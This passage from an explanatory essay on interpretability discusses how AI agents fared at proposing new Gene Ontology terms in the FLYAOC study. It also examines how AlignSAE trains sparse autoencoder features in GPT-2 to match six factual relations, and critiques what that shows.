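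Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they got no names or definitions for them, because Schut and colleagues deliberately used puzzles to avoid the need for new language. This may suit a chess player, who only has to find good moves, but a hospital can't record a diagnosis that its doctors can recognise only by comparing cases.

### Extending the ontology

A new ontology term needs a definition and a place among the existing terms. Curators add terms regularly, and adding one that a CBM lacks may also make the model more accurate. AI agents could propose terms, but the one direct test of this had poor results.

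In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) had agents read papers about fruit-fly genes and describe each gene's functions with terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do. To simulate missing concepts, they hid some rare terms, which affected 124 of the 770 correct annotations. The agents could choose another term or propose a description in their own words.

A team of agents using GPT-5-mini often found a nearby term, such as "heart development" when "adult heart development" was hidden. The team scored 48.4% for the hidden terms and 55.4% for the available ones, with partial credit for such answers. It also wrote 49 descriptions of its own. A language model matched 44 of these to some existing term, but only six to the right hidden one. The average similarity to the hidden terms was 0.19, where 1 is an exact match.

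Some of the other 38 descriptions may have been better than this suggests, because the matching step could have picked the wrong term for a good description. But the test was also easier than proposing a truly new term, because the hidden terms are public and GPT-5-mini may have seen them in training. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

The partial-credit score would mislead anyone who wants to extend an ontology. "Heart development" earns credit because it is close to the hidden term, but a curator who accepts it records a broader match and may never notice that a term is missing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents can often find the right area of biology but rarely propose useful new terms.

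### Training features to fit the terms

The remaining option is to keep the vocabulary and change the features. *AlignSAE* does this for GPT-2, an older language model, after training it to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. The questions concern six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. An SAE first trains in the usual way. It then sets aside one feature for each relation and leaves 10,000 others free. A second round of training adds three penalties:

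- **Alignment:** the feature for the relation in the question should be the most active of the six.
- **Separation:** the six features should not be correlated with the free ones.
- **Sufficiency:** a small classifier should be able to predict the answer from the six features alone.

This worked well in the model's middle layers. At layer 6, the right feature was the most active for every test question with familiar wording and 91.2% of those with new wording. The features also affected the answers. When a question asked for a person's birth date and the researchers added the direction for "university", GPT-2 could name the person's university instead. Such swaps gave exactly the right answer 84.7% of the time in the detailed results, although the abstract gives 94.8%.

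*AlignSAE* acknowledges that the training produces the one-to-one mapping, so these results do not show that GPT-2 itself has one feature per relation. Without the alignment penalty, the right feature was the most active only 16.7% of the time, the rate expected by chance with six relations.

The training can't add arbitrary features, because GPT-2 stays fixed while the SAE trains and the SAE can only use information already in the activations. At layer 0, the same procedure picked the right feature for only 23.8% of test questions. In a harder task with 20 relations and two-step questions, first-step accuracy was 38.4% early in the language model's own training and 100% later. The method therefore shows that the model carries information about the relations, but the researchers chose to divide it into exactly these features.

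A control with deliberately odd categories would show how much the choice of categories matters. A researcher could assign "birth city" and "employer" to the same feature, or split "university" into two features by the first letter of the person's name. If the SAE learned these categories just as well, its success with the original six would not be evidence that GPT-2 divides the relations the same way.

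Similarly, the swaps show that adding a direction can change an answer, but not that GPT-2 relies on that direction when it answers normally. To test this, one could remove the direction and check whether ordinary answers get worse.

Someone who only wants to control a model through known terms may not care whose categories the features follow. A preliminary test with 91 relations suggests that the method can handle a longer list. But a researcher who wants to know what the model represents still has to examine the free features. If feature 301 has no term, assigning other features to "seizure" and "fainting" will not give it one, and one or more free features will still represent the doubt in the notes.
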